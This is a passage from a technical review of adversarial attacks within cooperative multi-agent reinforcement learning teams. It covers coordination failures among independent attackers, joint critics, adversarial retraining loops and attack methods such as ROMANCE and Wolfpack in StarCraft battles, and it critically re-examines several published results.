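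With two attackers, striking earns 10 × 1/3 = 3.33 on average and waiting earns 4 × 2/3 = 2.67. Each attacker learns to strike more often, which makes striking even better for its partner, and they end up earning 10. With three attackers, striking is rewarded only if both partners strike, so it earns 10 × 1/9 = 1.11 on average, while waiting earns 4 × 4/9 = 1.78. Each attacker now learns to wait, which makes striking even worse for the others. Adding the third attacker therefore cuts the group's reward from 10 to 4, although the best joint policy still earns 10.

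In general, if each partner strikes with probability $p$, an attacker prefers striking when

$$10\,p^{\,m-1} > 4\,(1-p)^{m-1}$$

| Attackers | Striking earns, at p = 1/3 | Waiting earns, at p = 1/3 | Striking is better if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.33 | 2.67 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.11 | 1.78 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 1.19 | 0.42 |

The threshold approaches one half as the group grows. Attackers that initially strike half the time would learn to strike in a group of any size, so the outcome depends on their initial strike rate as well as the size of the group.

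This mechanism could produce a fall like the one in Niu and colleagues' results, but SMAC may not have the right structure for it. A Marine that holds its fire hurts its team whatever the other attackers do, so sabotage in SMAC is less all-or-nothing than in the example. Luring a group of teammates away, however, might take several attackers at once.

### Evidence from small cooperative games

Experiments on independent learners show the same problem. In the climbing game, which Claus and Boutilier introduced, two agents each choose one of three actions and both receive the reward in the table:

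| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent plays B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent plays C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Both should play A, but against a partner that chooses at random, A earns −6.33 on average, B −5.67 and C 1.67. The learners began by both playing C, which earned 5. Then one moved to B and the other followed, raising the reward to 6 and then 7. They stopped there because an agent that moves to A alone earns −30. Researchers call a good outcome like both playing A "shadowed", because the penalties when only one agent plays its part hide its value.

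Claus and Boutilier argue that independent and joint-action learners will both almost surely reach a Nash equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one, if exploration fades at a suitable rate. Joint-action learners do little better than independent ones, even though they learn that A played with A is worth 11. They weight the value of each combination by how often the partner has chosen its action in that combination, so their estimate of A's value stays low.

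Matignon and colleagues tested larger groups in a game with a similar trap. Each agent again has three actions. The group earns 10 if at least half of its members play A and the rest play C, but loses 100 if fewer than half play A and the rest play C. It earns 2 if at least half play B and the rest play C. In a noisy version of the game, this smaller prize varies at random. The table gives the percentage of 500 trials in which the agents found the best joint action in the noisy version:

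| Learning method | 2 agents | 3 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 100% | 98% | 6% | 10% |
| Recursive FMQ | 99% | 99% | 92% | 94% |

Q-learning is the standard method of estimating the value of each action from experience. Its success rate collapsed when a fourth agent joined, even though Matignon and colleagues gave larger groups more practice, from 10,000 rounds with two agents to 80,000 with five. When it failed, the agents always settled together on a worse equilibrium. Without random rewards, it succeeded in every trial at every group size. The failure therefore required several learners, a shadowed optimum and random rewards together.

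The collapse and the fall in SMAC come at the same group size by coincidence, but the fall may also depend on training settings, as the success of independent Q-learning did. In a two-agent game with the same penalty of 100, changing only how fast exploration faded moved the success rate of independent Q-learning from 0% to 96.6%, so Matignon and colleagues tuned the settings by trial and error. Niu and colleagues list one set of core PPO settings for all their attacks, and settings that suit three attackers may not suit four.

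Recursive FMQ did better because it values an action partly by the highest reward the action has ever brought, and gives that reward more weight when it recurs often. A partner's failed experiments then count for less. However, the method works only in single-step games. An older method, distributed Q-learning, discards every disappointing result as if a partner's exploration had caused it. It always found the best joint action in the noise-free version of this game but never in the noisy one, because it treated lucky rewards as normal. Attackers in a real battle face plenty of noise, including the random choices of the frozen team's policies, so ignoring all disappointing results is risky for them.

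Independent learners do succeed in many tasks. In another of Matignon and colleagues' tests, four predators had to surround a prey that they could see only roughly. Independent Q-learners needed more than 5,000 trials to make their first captures, but improved quickly after that.

### What joint training repairs

The most common form of joint training uses a joint critic, a value network that takes every agent's actions and observations as input. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) proves that, once the critics have learned the correct values, a joint critic and separate critics push each agent's policy in the same direction on average. Many papers, however, credit joint critics with teaching agents to cooperate.

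The strike-or-wait example shows why. With three attackers, a joint critic can learn that striking together is worth 10. But each attacker still chooses its own action and learns only from what its partners actually do. While each partner strikes with probability 1/3, both strike in one case out of nine, so the joint critic values striking at 10 in that case and 0 in the rest, which averages 1.11. A separate critic learns this average directly, so waiting looks better than striking with either critic.

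The joint critic also makes the updates noisier. In this example, its estimates for striking have a standard deviation of 3.14, while a separate critic always gives the same estimate. Lyu and colleagues prove that a joint critic can never reduce this kind of noise and often adds to it. But its values are easier to learn, because it can distinguish a change in a partner's action from a change in the environment. It therefore helps with shifting partners and unclear credit, but not with shadowed outcomes.

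The experimental results match the proofs. In the climbing game, with 50 runs per method, both kinds of critic led the agents to a suboptimal outcome, while a single controller that picked both agents' actions always found the best one. In another task, two agents had to push a heavy box together to either a near target worth 10 or a far one worth 100. With both kinds of critic, the agents settled for the near target. In SMAC, the two kinds of critic performed about equally well, which suggests that joint critics would not have made a large difference to Niu and colleagues' independent attackers.

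The proofs apply to critics that use the agents' histories. Many practical methods use the state of the environment instead. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can bias learning when agents observe only part of the state. For example, a critic that uses the state may assign no value to gathering information that the state already contains. The bias made little difference in most of the popular benchmarks tested, where agents observe much of what they need. The paper recommends critics that use both the state and the histories.

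In another form of joint training, agents update one after another. In *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), each agent's update takes into account the changes earlier agents have just made, and the idealised procedure guarantees that no round of updates lowers the group's expected return. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) builds on the same guarantee. Updating in turn solves the problem of the two doors because the first attacker moves to its partner's door, and the partner then has a reason to stay.

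A guarantee of steady improvement doesn't ensure that three attackers learn to strike. When each strikes with probability 1/3, the group's average reward is 1.56. It rises to 1.78 if the first attacker switches to always waiting, to 2.67 when the second does the same, and to 4 when the third does. Every update is an improvement, but the group still ends up at the worse equilibrium, where all three wait and any attacker that strikes alone reduces the reward to zero. The guarantee prevents the reward from falling during training, but it can't ensure that a larger group ends up ahead of a smaller one that trained separately.

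Sharing observations doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. The attackers in Niu and colleagues' sharing attack see the same merged information, but each still samples its own action. If they explore separately, they can learn to wait for the same reason as before. A signal that makes them explore together, such as Celli and colleagues' shared random signal, would help. If all the attackers strike together in a third of their attempts, they quickly learn that striking is worth 10.

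### Attackers that compete for the same gain

Selfish attackers can have good reason to obstruct each other, because whatever one takes is unavailable to the others, whereas attackers with a common reward do so only by mistake. *Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) studies a game with selfish attackers, in which a team tries to share a resource fairly but some members defect and maximise their own take. The harm to the team is a by-product of that goal.

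Six agents play for 100 steps. Each step offers one unit of the resource, and each agent either claims it or yields. With $m$ claimers, each claimer receives

$$g(m) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m = 1 \\ (1-c)/m & \text{if } m \ge 2 \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the fraction that a contest wastes. If nobody claims, the unit goes to the agent that has collected least.

Suppose the rest of the team always yields. A lone defector then collects one unit per step. If a second defector also claims and $c$ = 0.3, each gets 0.35, so the newcomer gains 0.35 and the first loses 0.65. Yielding would earn the newcomer nothing, so both claim at every step and together collect 0.7. If they took turns, they would collect 1. Coordination would thus multiply their joint take by $1/(1-c)$, which is 1.43 at $c$ = 0.3 and 10 at $c$ = 0.9. Better learning algorithms won't remove this kind of interference. The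 defectors would need a common goal or some way to hold each other to taking turns.

Whether such collisions count as interference depends on the adversary reward. An attacker rewarded only for destroying the resource loses nothing when it collides with another attacker, since every contest destroys a fraction $c$ of the unit.

The rule also gives the loyal members a defence. If a member contests a lone defector's claim, each of them receives $(1-c)/2$; otherwise the defector receives 1 and the member nothing. But contesting when there is no defector wastes the resource. Savcı's method, called CAN, trains the loyal members to infer the number of defectors from everyone's past claims and takings, and to contest only as much as needed.

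To test a trained team, Savcı freezes it, trains new defectors against it and measures how far they exceed their fair share:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{the defectors' share of everything delivered}}{\text{the defectors' share of the team's members}}$$

A value of 1 is exactly fair. In one test, the defectors formed a coalition with a single shared policy that maximised their total take. The team had trained with up to four defectors among its six members. The results are averages over five seeds:

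| Defectors | ρ at c = 0.3 | ρ at c = 0.5 | ρ at c = 0.7 | ρ at c = 0.9 | Highest possible ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.51 | 1.60 | 6 |
| Two | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 3 |
| Three | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 |

Savcı concludes that larger coalitions are easier to resist, because they leave fewer loyal members to exploit. At $c$ = 0.3, this conclusion depends on the measure. The highest possible ρ falls as defectors are added, since three defectors out of six have a fair share of one half and can at most double it. Converting ρ to shares of the resource gives 20.3% for one defector, 37.0% for two and 53.5% for three. These exceed the fair shares by 3.7, 3.7 and 3.5 percentage points, so the coalition's excess hardly changed with its size. As a fraction of the excess available, it rose from 4% to 7%. The conclusion is safer from $c$ = 0.5 upwards, where two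 or three defectors gained almost nothing by any measure.

The test provides little evidence about rivalry, because the coalition's members shared a goal and a policy, and Savcı did not train a group of separately selfish defectors for comparison. The coordinated group gained little against this team, but an uncoordinated group might have gained just as little, or even less.

A different test kept one defector for every six agents, so the highest possible ρ stayed at 6. With $c$ = 0.9, ρ fell from 2.5 to 1.5 as the team grew from 6 agents to 48, although CAN had trained only with teams of six. A single defector in a large team was much harder to resist, and ρ reached 8.8 in a team of 24. One defector's claims barely change the averages that the loyal members respond to, so the loyal members start contesting late. In these tests, more defectors were easier to resist because they were easier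 to notice.

Trained defectors may also not be the worst case. Against a CAN team that had trained with at most two defectors, a trained defector learned to hold back until near the end of the game, when punishment could no longer hurt it much. At $c$ = 0.9, its ρ was 1.20, while a defector that claimed at every step reached 3.93. But ρ measures a share, and nearly every contest at $c$ = 0.9 destroys most of the unit, so the constant claimer may not have collected more. The trained defector took a fifth of the 96 units delivered, or about 19. The constant claimer would have collected less if its claims had reduced the total below about 29 units. It may still have harmed the team more, and the coalition test included no coalition of constant claimers.

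Savcı also compared three forms of adversarial training, here meaning the training of the team:

- against one defector that learns alongside it;
- against a population of four such defectors;
- against a "league" that keeps every past defector and regularly adds a new one trained to exploit the current team.

At $c$ = 0.3, all three brought ρ for a new trained defector to about 1.48. At $c$ = 0.5, the averages ranged from 1.18 to 1.46, and five seeds were too few to tell them apart. Teams that had trained only against a constant claimer did worse, at 1.90 and 2.03. Training against defectors that learn therefore seems to matter, but there is no sign that the number of defectors the team faces during training does.

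Adversarial training alone wasn't enough. Savcı used the same league training on teams with three other fairness goals from the literature and scored each team on its worse result against a trained defector or a constant claimer. At $c$ = 0.5, one of these teams held ρ to 1.02 but wasted half the resource even without defectors. The other two wasted almost nothing but let ρ reach about 2.0, compared with 1.72 for CAN.

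### How to isolate interference

An experimenter could test whether attackers with a common reward obstruct each other by taking four trained attackers and replacing one or more of them with copies of the loyal members whose places they took. The experimenter would measure the adversary reward for all 16 combinations of attackers and loyal members, with no further training. Returning a loyal member should normally help the team and lower the adversary reward. If the reward rises instead, the replaced attacker was obstructing the others.

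Interference during learning needs a different test, which starts with three trained attackers and adds a fourth that is initially an exact copy of a loyal member. If the adversary reward is defined the same way for both groups, the four begin with exactly the reward that the three had. Training then continues for the same number of battles under two conditions, one where only the fourth attacker learns and one where all four learn at once. If the reward drops and stays down only when all four learn at once, simultaneous learning is the cause. If it drops in both cases, the cause is more likely the method or its settings. Running the test with and without the influence bonus would show whether the bonus caused the fall in Niu and colleagues' results, and adding a joint critic or one-by-one updates would show which of them helps.

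In every version, each attacker should act only on its own observations, so that the comparison doesn't mix interference with information sharing. Each version also needs more than five seeds. If results in both groups varied as much as the four attackers' did, an 80% chance of detecting a 0.64-point difference would require roughly 13 runs per group.

In *Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces*, Barton, Waytowich and Asher (2018) propose a measure that could supplement the reward. It uses convergent cross mapping, a technique from ecology, to estimate how strongly one agent's actions influence another's over time. They argue that good performance doesn't prove coordination, and report that in earlier work, learned agents scored almost the same on this measure as agents programmed to act independently. A high score would show that the attackers affect each other, but the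 reward comparisons would still be needed to tell whether they help or obstruct each other.

The experiment is simpler for selfish attackers. In Savcı's game, one could train two or three defectors against the same frozen team, once with each defector maximising its own take and once with all of them maximising their combined take. The difference in the total they collect shows how much they lose by competing with each other.

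## What happens when the team is retrained against several attackers

The basic form of adversarial training, here in the sense of training the team, is a loop. Developers freeze a group of attackers and train the team against them. Then they freeze the team, train new attackers against it, and start again. If $J$ is the team's expected return and $k$ counts the rounds, one round is

$$\pi^\nu_{k+1} \approx \arg\max_{\pi^\nu} J(\pi^\nu, \pi^\alpha_k), \qquad \pi^\alpha_{k+1} \approx \arg\min_{\pi^\alpha} J(\pi^\nu_{k+1}, \pi^\alpha)$$

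In the first half of a round, the attackers are frozen and become part of the team's environment, so the team learns an ordinary cooperative task that includes these attackers. It gets no reward for playing well without them or for withstanding attackers that behave differently. In the second half, the team is frozen and new attackers are trained against it, which should expose its remaining weaknesses so that the next round can remove them. But a team that trains only against the latest attackers can lose what it learned against earlier ones. In the two-site game, the loop never settles if the defender always guards the site attacked last and the attackers always switch to the other.

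### Winning only under attack

Peng and colleagues retrained a team against three attackers at once. The attackers are bystanders, so the team keeps all its members and can in principle learn to win.

Their adversary reward is a sum of visible signs of trouble, such as damage and delay, which the experimenters weight by hand. The recurrent network $M$ that estimates it from the attackers' observations $o_t$ learns from the final result $R_{\text{end}}$, which is zero if the victims succeed and large if they fail, by minimising

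$$\Big(R_{\text{end}} - \sum_t M(o_t)\Big)^2$$

In 8m, this reward cut the victims' win rate by 80% on average, compared with 20% for the traditional adversary reward from two-player games. Training two attackers took 2 million episodes instead of 18 million. In 6h_vs_8z, a harder battle in which six Hydralisks (units that shoot) face eight Zealots, both rewards cut the win rate by 90%.

Peng and colleagues also trained groups of one, two and three attackers in 8m, MMM and 6h_vs_8z. Larger groups did more harm in all three battles, though the paper shows this only as training curves. It doesn't compare these groups with the same number of untrained bystanders or with attackers trained separately, so some of the increase may come from having more units on the battlefield, and the contribution of joint training is unknown.

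For the retraining test, they froze three attackers and trained the team against them:

| Team's win rate | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Three attackers | 0% | 80% |
| No attack | 95% | 35% |

This battle is MMM in the paper's text but 6h_vs_8z in the table's caption. MMM is more likely, because the paper's main results for it are 0% under attack and 96% without, almost the same as the figures before retraining. According to the text, retraining did not converge, so the 80% and 35% describe a policy that was still changing, and stopping at another time might have given a different balance.

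After retraining, the team won more than twice as often with the attackers present as without them. It had apparently adapted to the usual behavior of these three attackers and played badly without it. General caution would not explain the difference in win rate.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the attackers appear. If they are present in a fraction $q$ of battles, the retrained team wins more often overall when

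$$0.80\,q + 0.35\,(1-q) > 0.95\,(1-q)$$

which requires $q$ to be above 0.43. Few developers would expect an attack in nearly half of all battles, and the calculation even assumes that the attackers never change.

An obvious remedy is to include battles without attackers in the retraining, but Peng and colleagues do not report trying this. In Gleave and colleagues' experiment, a similar mixture restored much of the runner's ordinary skill, but that runner faced a single opponent.

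Forgetting can also appear only after several rounds of retraining. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) compared three retraining loops for wind-farm controllers, testing the controllers from every round against every attacker and in clean conditions. With the Arms Race loop, clean performance dropped sharply and was worst at the fourth iteration. With the SSP loop, the controllers forgot how to work in clean conditions after the eighth iteration. Controllers trained with the Self-Play loop kept their clean performance, and that loop also produced the most damaging attackers. These attackers falsified sensor readings, so the results may not apply directly to adversarial policies, but they suggest that forgetting depends on how developers run the loop and that a test after one round can miss it.

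### New attackers find new weaknesses

Training new attackers against a retrained team is a harder test than using the fixed attackers it was retrained against. Peng and colleagues ran this harder test on PATROL, a defence that Wenbo Guo and colleagues published in 2023. PATROL models training as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds, and aims to balance resisting attacks with performing the ordinary task. The test used 1m, a battle between one victim Marine and one enemy Marine, with neutral Marines as attackers.

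| Victim in 1m | Under attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4% | 100% |
| PATROL, original attacker | 82% | 98% |
| PATROL, attackers retrained in a different number | 38% | 98% |

PATROL barely reduced the victim's ordinary skill, unlike the simple retraining. Peng and colleagues conclude that PATROL's robustness collapses against the new attackers. That seems too strong, since with PATROL the victim still won 38% of battles, compared with 4% with no defence.

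The fall from 82% to 38% also has two possible causes. The new attackers had trained against the defended victim, and there was a different number of them, which the paper doesn't give. Training one new attacker against the defended victim would show how much of the fall comes from retraining alone. The test also provides little evidence about whether a team could defend itself this way, because the victim was a single Marine and PATROL was designed for games between two agents.

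Retraining can leave old weaknesses in place. Gleave and colleagues' new blockers, which tripped the retrained runner by lying on the ground, also beat the original runner. So the original runner already had this weakness, but the earlier blocker had found an easier way to win.

More rounds of retraining bring diminishing returns, at least in the board game Go. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports on successive versions of a Go program, each with one more round of retraining than the last. In one test, the versions played an attacker that had trained against a different defended program, so none of them had trained against it. Their results against this attacker improved over the first four rounds and then leveled off. Even so, the attacker won only 5% of games against the ninth version, which suggests that the retraining gave real protection against an unfamiliar attacker.

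The other program was less well protected. An attacker trained against the ninth version won 66% of games against it when the program's search made 256 visits to possible positions per move, and 36% when it made 4,096. The experimenters could have concluded that retraining protects well against new attackers or that it protects badly if they had tested in only one direction, so a single unfamiliar attacker is a poor test of robustness.

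### Sabotage that teaches the team nothing

The loop can only teach the team something if a better response to the attackers exists. In a cooperative task, an attacker that belongs to the team can often make sure that none does. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage, because the attacker also ruins the reward that it would normally share. A small game like the one they use shows the problem. Both players receive the number in the table:

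| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim plays A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Victim plays B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A partner that minimises the reward always plays E. The victim then gets −1 whatever it does, so training doesn't favour A or B. The victim could have learned something useful from a partner that played D against A, because switching to B would have earned it more.

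Lauffer and colleagues' solution is to allow only attackers that would be sensible partners for someone. An attacker's policy $\pi_i$ must be a best response to at least one possible policy $\pi'_{-i}$ of the other players:

$$\max_{\pi_i} O_i(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_i \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi'_{-i}) \text{ for some } \pi'_{-i}$$

Here $O_i$ is the attacker's goal, such as minimising the victim's reward. The rule excludes E because it is never a best response. It keeps C, which is best against A, and D, which is best against B. An attacker restricted to C and D can exploit a victim that always plays A or always plays B. The victim does best by playing A half the time and B half the time, which guarantees it an average of 0.5.

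It is hard to check in a large game whether a policy is a best response to anything. Rational Policy Gradient, Lauffer and colleagues' algorithm, avoids the check by giving each attacker a training partner called a manipulator. The attacker plays with the manipulator in a separate copy of the game, where it learns only to maximise its normal reward. The algorithm adjusts the manipulator so that what the attacker learns from this cooperation makes it harmful to the victim. With $\theta$ for the attacker's parameters, $\theta^M$ for the manipulator's and $U$ for the normal reward, a simplified update (leaving out step sizes) is

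$$\theta' = \theta + \nabla_\theta U(\theta, \theta^M), \qquad \theta^M \leftarrow \theta^M + \nabla_{\theta^M} O(\theta')$$

The second formula takes the gradient through the attacker's learning step, so it measures how a change in the manipulator would change the attacker. The manipulator is needed only during training.

In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare meals together, the method found a weakness that plain sabotage would have hidden. A policy trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with the rational attacker. The policy relied on both cooks moving around each other clockwise, but the attacker moved counterclockwise, which also works if both cooks do it.

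Lauffer and colleagues tested whether such attackers also make good training partners by training victims in several ways and then freezing them. They used a version of the game STORM in which two agents earn a reward for collecting coins of the same colour and can't see each other's position. The table gives the victims' average reward against three attacks. "Regret" means how much worse the victim does with the attacker than another agent would.

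| How the victim trained | Unrestricted attacker | Rational attacker, minimising reward | Rational attacker, maximising regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rational attackers, minimising reward | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Rational attackers, maximising regret | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Ordinary adversarial training failed completely because the attacker did not collect coins and the victim learned nothing. Victims trained against either kind of rational attacker did well against both. The victim trained by self-play seemed robust against the attacker that minimised the victim's reward, but the attacker that maximised regret cut the victim's score to 0.16.

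None of these victims could earn anything with the unrestricted attacker, which collected no coins. Training with rational attackers therefore protects against partners that behave in unfamiliar ways, but not against partners that act to make the team fail. A hostile attacker need not obey the restriction. The attacker in Lin and colleagues' battle, for example, abandoned its team and hid, which is probably not the best response to any reasonable team.

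A larger team can learn to compensate for some of the harm one saboteur does, but each additional saboteur leaves it less able to respond. Once the loyal members would lose even with perfect play, as with four Marines against eight, retraining can no longer raise the win rate, though it may still reduce the damage. A team can therefore learn less from training against more attackers. Bystanders like those in Peng and colleagues' work don't cause this problem just by refusing to help, because the team never depended on them.

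Lauffer and colleagues describe their method for two players. Their formal rule covers any number of players, but it tests each agent separately. With several attackers, each could be a good partner for a different hypothetical team, even if no team could work with all of them at once. Anyone extending the method to several attackers would have to decide whether to allow such groups.

### Why coordination matters more against a team that learns

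A team that keeps learning learns to anticipate a fixed plan, so the attackers do better if they vary it. If the plan needs several attackers, they have to change it together. This is why the shared coin in the two-site game helped only against a defender that adapted. The advantage disappears once developers freeze the team and new attackers can train against it.

The retraining loop can create this kind of coordination even if the attackers have no shared coin. Many versions of the loop keep a pool of past attackers so that the team doesn't forget them, as Savcı's league does. Suppose the pool holds whole groups, and the trainer draws one group $z$ for each battle. Over many battles, the team then faces the joint policy

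$$\sum_z p(z) \prod_i \pi_i^{(z)}(a_i \mid h_i)$$

which has the same form as a policy with a shared coin. The draw makes all the attackers switch plans at once. If the trainer instead draws each attacker separately, the team will mostly meet attackers from different groups, which never trained together and may obstruct each other. A team that does well against such mixtures may still be unprepared for an intact group.

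Sharing observations might also become more useful after retraining. An attacker can succeed against a frozen team with a routine that hardly depends on the situation, such as hiding. A retrained team may have several responses, and attackers that pool their observations could recognise sooner which one it is using. This is a conjecture, because no experiment has measured the gain from sharing both before and after retraining.

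### From one kind of attacker to another

No published study appears to have retrained a team against attackers that share information and then tested it against independent ones, or the reverse. Niu and colleagues compared the two kinds of attacker directly, but they kept the team frozen and left defences to future research. Savcı came closest by testing a retrained team against a coalition with a single policy. But every agent in that game acts on the same public record, so the coalition had no private observations to share.

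If each sharing attacker keeps its own view, a team that limits the best possible sharing attackers to some adversary reward must also limit the best possible independent attackers to that reward or less. Limiting the best independent attackers does not guarantee the same limit on the sharing ones.

Real retraining uses a few trained groups instead of the best possible attackers, and Peng and colleagues' team of agents shows how closely a team can adapt to one group. A team retrained against sharing attackers could therefore still lose to independent ones. To check this, an experimenter could retrain two copies of a team, one against each kind of attacker, then test each copy against new attackers of both kinds and with no attackers. The number of attackers would have to stay the same whenever they are present, or the results would have the same ambiguity as the PATROL test.

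*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence on how far robustness carries over. The researchers trained teams on 18 tasks involving robot hands, quadrotors, traffic lights and power grids, changing one training setting at a time. They tested each team under 13 disturbances: six to observations, six to actions and one to the environment. The disturbances to observations and actions affected either all agents weakly or one agent more strongly. Most of the 82,620 reported experiments are repeated tests of the same 3,060 trained teams.

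The study separates robustness, the return a team earns during a disturbance, from resilience, the return it earns afterwards, starting from the state the disturbance left it in. Teams that withstood one type of disturbance to their observations tended to withstand the others. Correlations across disturbances to observations, actions and the environment were significantly lower. The correlations also differed between disturbances to one agent and disturbances to all agents, the comparison closest to a change in the number of attackers.

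Li and colleagues conclude that robustness does not generalise across either division, and even describe the disturbances as uncorrelated, but their tests show only that some correlations are lower than others. The result for one agent versus all (p < 0.05) is also less secure than it looks. The test seems to have counted each pair of disturbances twice and compared each disturbance with itself, because its degrees of freedom imply 144 correlations, while 12 disturbances form only 66 pairs. With a correct count, the difference might no longer be significant.

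The study also didn't retrain its teams against the disturbances, so it shows whether teams that withstand one disturbance also withstand another, but not whether training against one protects against another. On the effect of training, the study cites M3DDPG, whose teams train against small disturbances to all agents but fail when a single agent receives a large one.

Peng and colleagues' results for CAMP, a defence against tampering with the environment, support the same conclusion. In 1m, a victim with CAMP won 6% of battles under attack, hardly more than the 4% it won without a defence. At the road intersection, CAMP raised the win rate under attack from 28% to 44%. But it also raised the rate without an attack from 72% to 82%, so the gain under attack may simply come from better driving in general.

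Li and colleagues found that ordinary performance and robustness rose together under mild disturbances, though the link weakened as the disturbances did more damage. Choosing the best training settings for each task improved ordinary performance by 53%, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60% on average. These gains are probably somewhat optimistic, because they chose the settings using the same scores they reported. The gains are still large enough that a fair test of retraining should tune the original team's settings as carefully as the retrained team's.

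Early stopping was one of the settings that helped most consistently. Robustness kept changing after ordinary performance had levelled off, so Li and colleagues saved the version with the best combined score instead of the last one. This might have helped Peng and colleagues, whose retraining never converged, if they had saved versions of the team during training and picked one that did well both with and without attackers. They would have needed to compare the versions using a separate group of attackers, to avoid picking one that did well only against the three it trained with.

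## Training methods designed for varied or coordinated attacks

The team that Peng and colleagues retrained adapted to three fixed attackers but lost much of its ordinary skill. Later training methods try to avoid this by varying the attack, disrupting several members together, or both. Most use a program that observes the whole battle instead of separate attackers. The program takes control of some team members and makes them act badly, often for only a few steps before they return to cooperating.

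### An evolving population of attackers

In 2023, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues introduced ROMANCE in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*. Each of its attackers can disrupt only one team member at a time, and only four to eight times per battle. The attacker learns only which member to disrupt and when, because the disrupted member always takes the action that its own network values least.

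An attacker with few disruptions tends to use them all at the start. To prevent this, the method compares the attacker's choices $v$ with a reference distribution $p_{\text{ref}}$ that mostly leaves the team alone. The attacker maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(-r_t - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(v \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the team's reward and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. Attacking therefore carries a cost, and the attacker learns to save its disruptions for moments when they do the most harm.

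The method keeps an archive of attackers and repeats four steps:

1. Select several attackers from the archive, favouring those that do the most harm.
2. Freeze the team and train these attackers further, with a bonus for choosing different victims and moments from each other.
3. Add a new attacker to the archive if it differs enough from the most similar one there. Otherwise, keep one of the two at random. When the archive is full, drop the oldest attacker.
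4. Freeze the attackers and train the team against them with QMIX.

Yuan and colleagues tested the teams in six SMAC battles against attackers from separate runs of the same method. Averaged over the battles, ordinary QMIX teams won 32% of the time and ROMANCE teams 83%. Without an attack, they won 95% and 96%, so ROMANCE training did not visibly weaken normal play. Under attack, teams trained against one attacker that learned alongside them won 58% of the time, and teams trained against a population of attackers with no diversity goal won 70%. Variety therefore seems to help here, although Savcı found no clear benefit from a population of defectors in the resource game.

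In MMM, when an attack drew a Marauder away, the rest of the trained team fell back and waited for it to rejoin them, while an ordinary QMIX team continued its assault.

### Striking the members that respond

If only one member misbehaves at a time, the others can cover for it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed an attack that also disrupts the members who would do so. Each wave lasts four steps:

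1. A planner picks the starting moment. It predicts the next states and estimates how much the whole wave would reduce the team's value $Q^{tot}$, then favours moments with a large reduction.
2. The program picks one member at random and forces it to take the action that minimises $Q^{tot}$.
3. It works out which teammates would respond most. To do this, it calculates how a learning update that made up for the lost value would change each teammate's own action values, and selects the $m$ teammates whose values change most.
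4. For the next three steps, it forces those $m$ teammates to take the actions that minimise $Q^{tot}$.

The third step predicts a response rather than observing one, because a trained team does not update its values during a battle. In one MMM example, the step still chose sensible targets: the healer, the member guarding the first victim, and two members shooting at the enemies threatening it.

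Ordinary QMIX teams won 98.7% of battles without an attack, 69.6% against ROMANCE's attackers and 39.4% against Wolfpack, averaged over six battles. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that coordinated attacks are much more harmful. But they gave both attacks the same number of attack steps, and Wolfpack can disrupt up to four members in one step. The table gives the largest number of actions each attack could force, calculated from the published settings:

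| Battle | Forced actions, ROMANCE's attackers | Forced actions, Wolfpack | Team's win rate, ROMANCE's attackers | Team's win rate, Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 4 | 4 | 66.5% | 31.0% |
| 3s_vs_3z | 8 | 8 | 72.4% | 84.4% |
| 2s3z | 8 | 14 | 54.0% | 39.8% |
| 8m | 4 | 10 | 71.2% | 11.4% |
| 1c3s5z | 8 | 26 | 83.0% | 59.2% |
| MMM | 8 | 26 | 70.6% | 10.4% |

Only the first two battles give a fair comparison, and their results conflict. The paper's appendix swaps the budgets for these two battles, but within each battle both attacks still have the same budget. When the team used two other learning algorithms, VDN and QPLEX, Wolfpack did more harm in both battles, by 3 to 34 percentage points. So the choice of targets and timing probably matters, but the large gaps in 8m and MMM are also partly due to the number of forced actions.

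An ablation by Lee and colleagues offers better evidence. In 8m and MMM, they compared Wolfpack with a version that disrupted the same number of team members but chose the follow-up victims and the timing of the attacks at random. Wolfpack did more harm than this version, and more than one that always attacked the first victim's nearest neighbours.

Even a program that controls every victim may miss the most harmful combination of actions. Because of how QMIX combines individual values, a team member's lowest-valued action is the worst one whatever the other members do. The program therefore can't find a plan in which one member's most harmful action depends on what another does. It coordinates the attack by choosing which members to disrupt and when.

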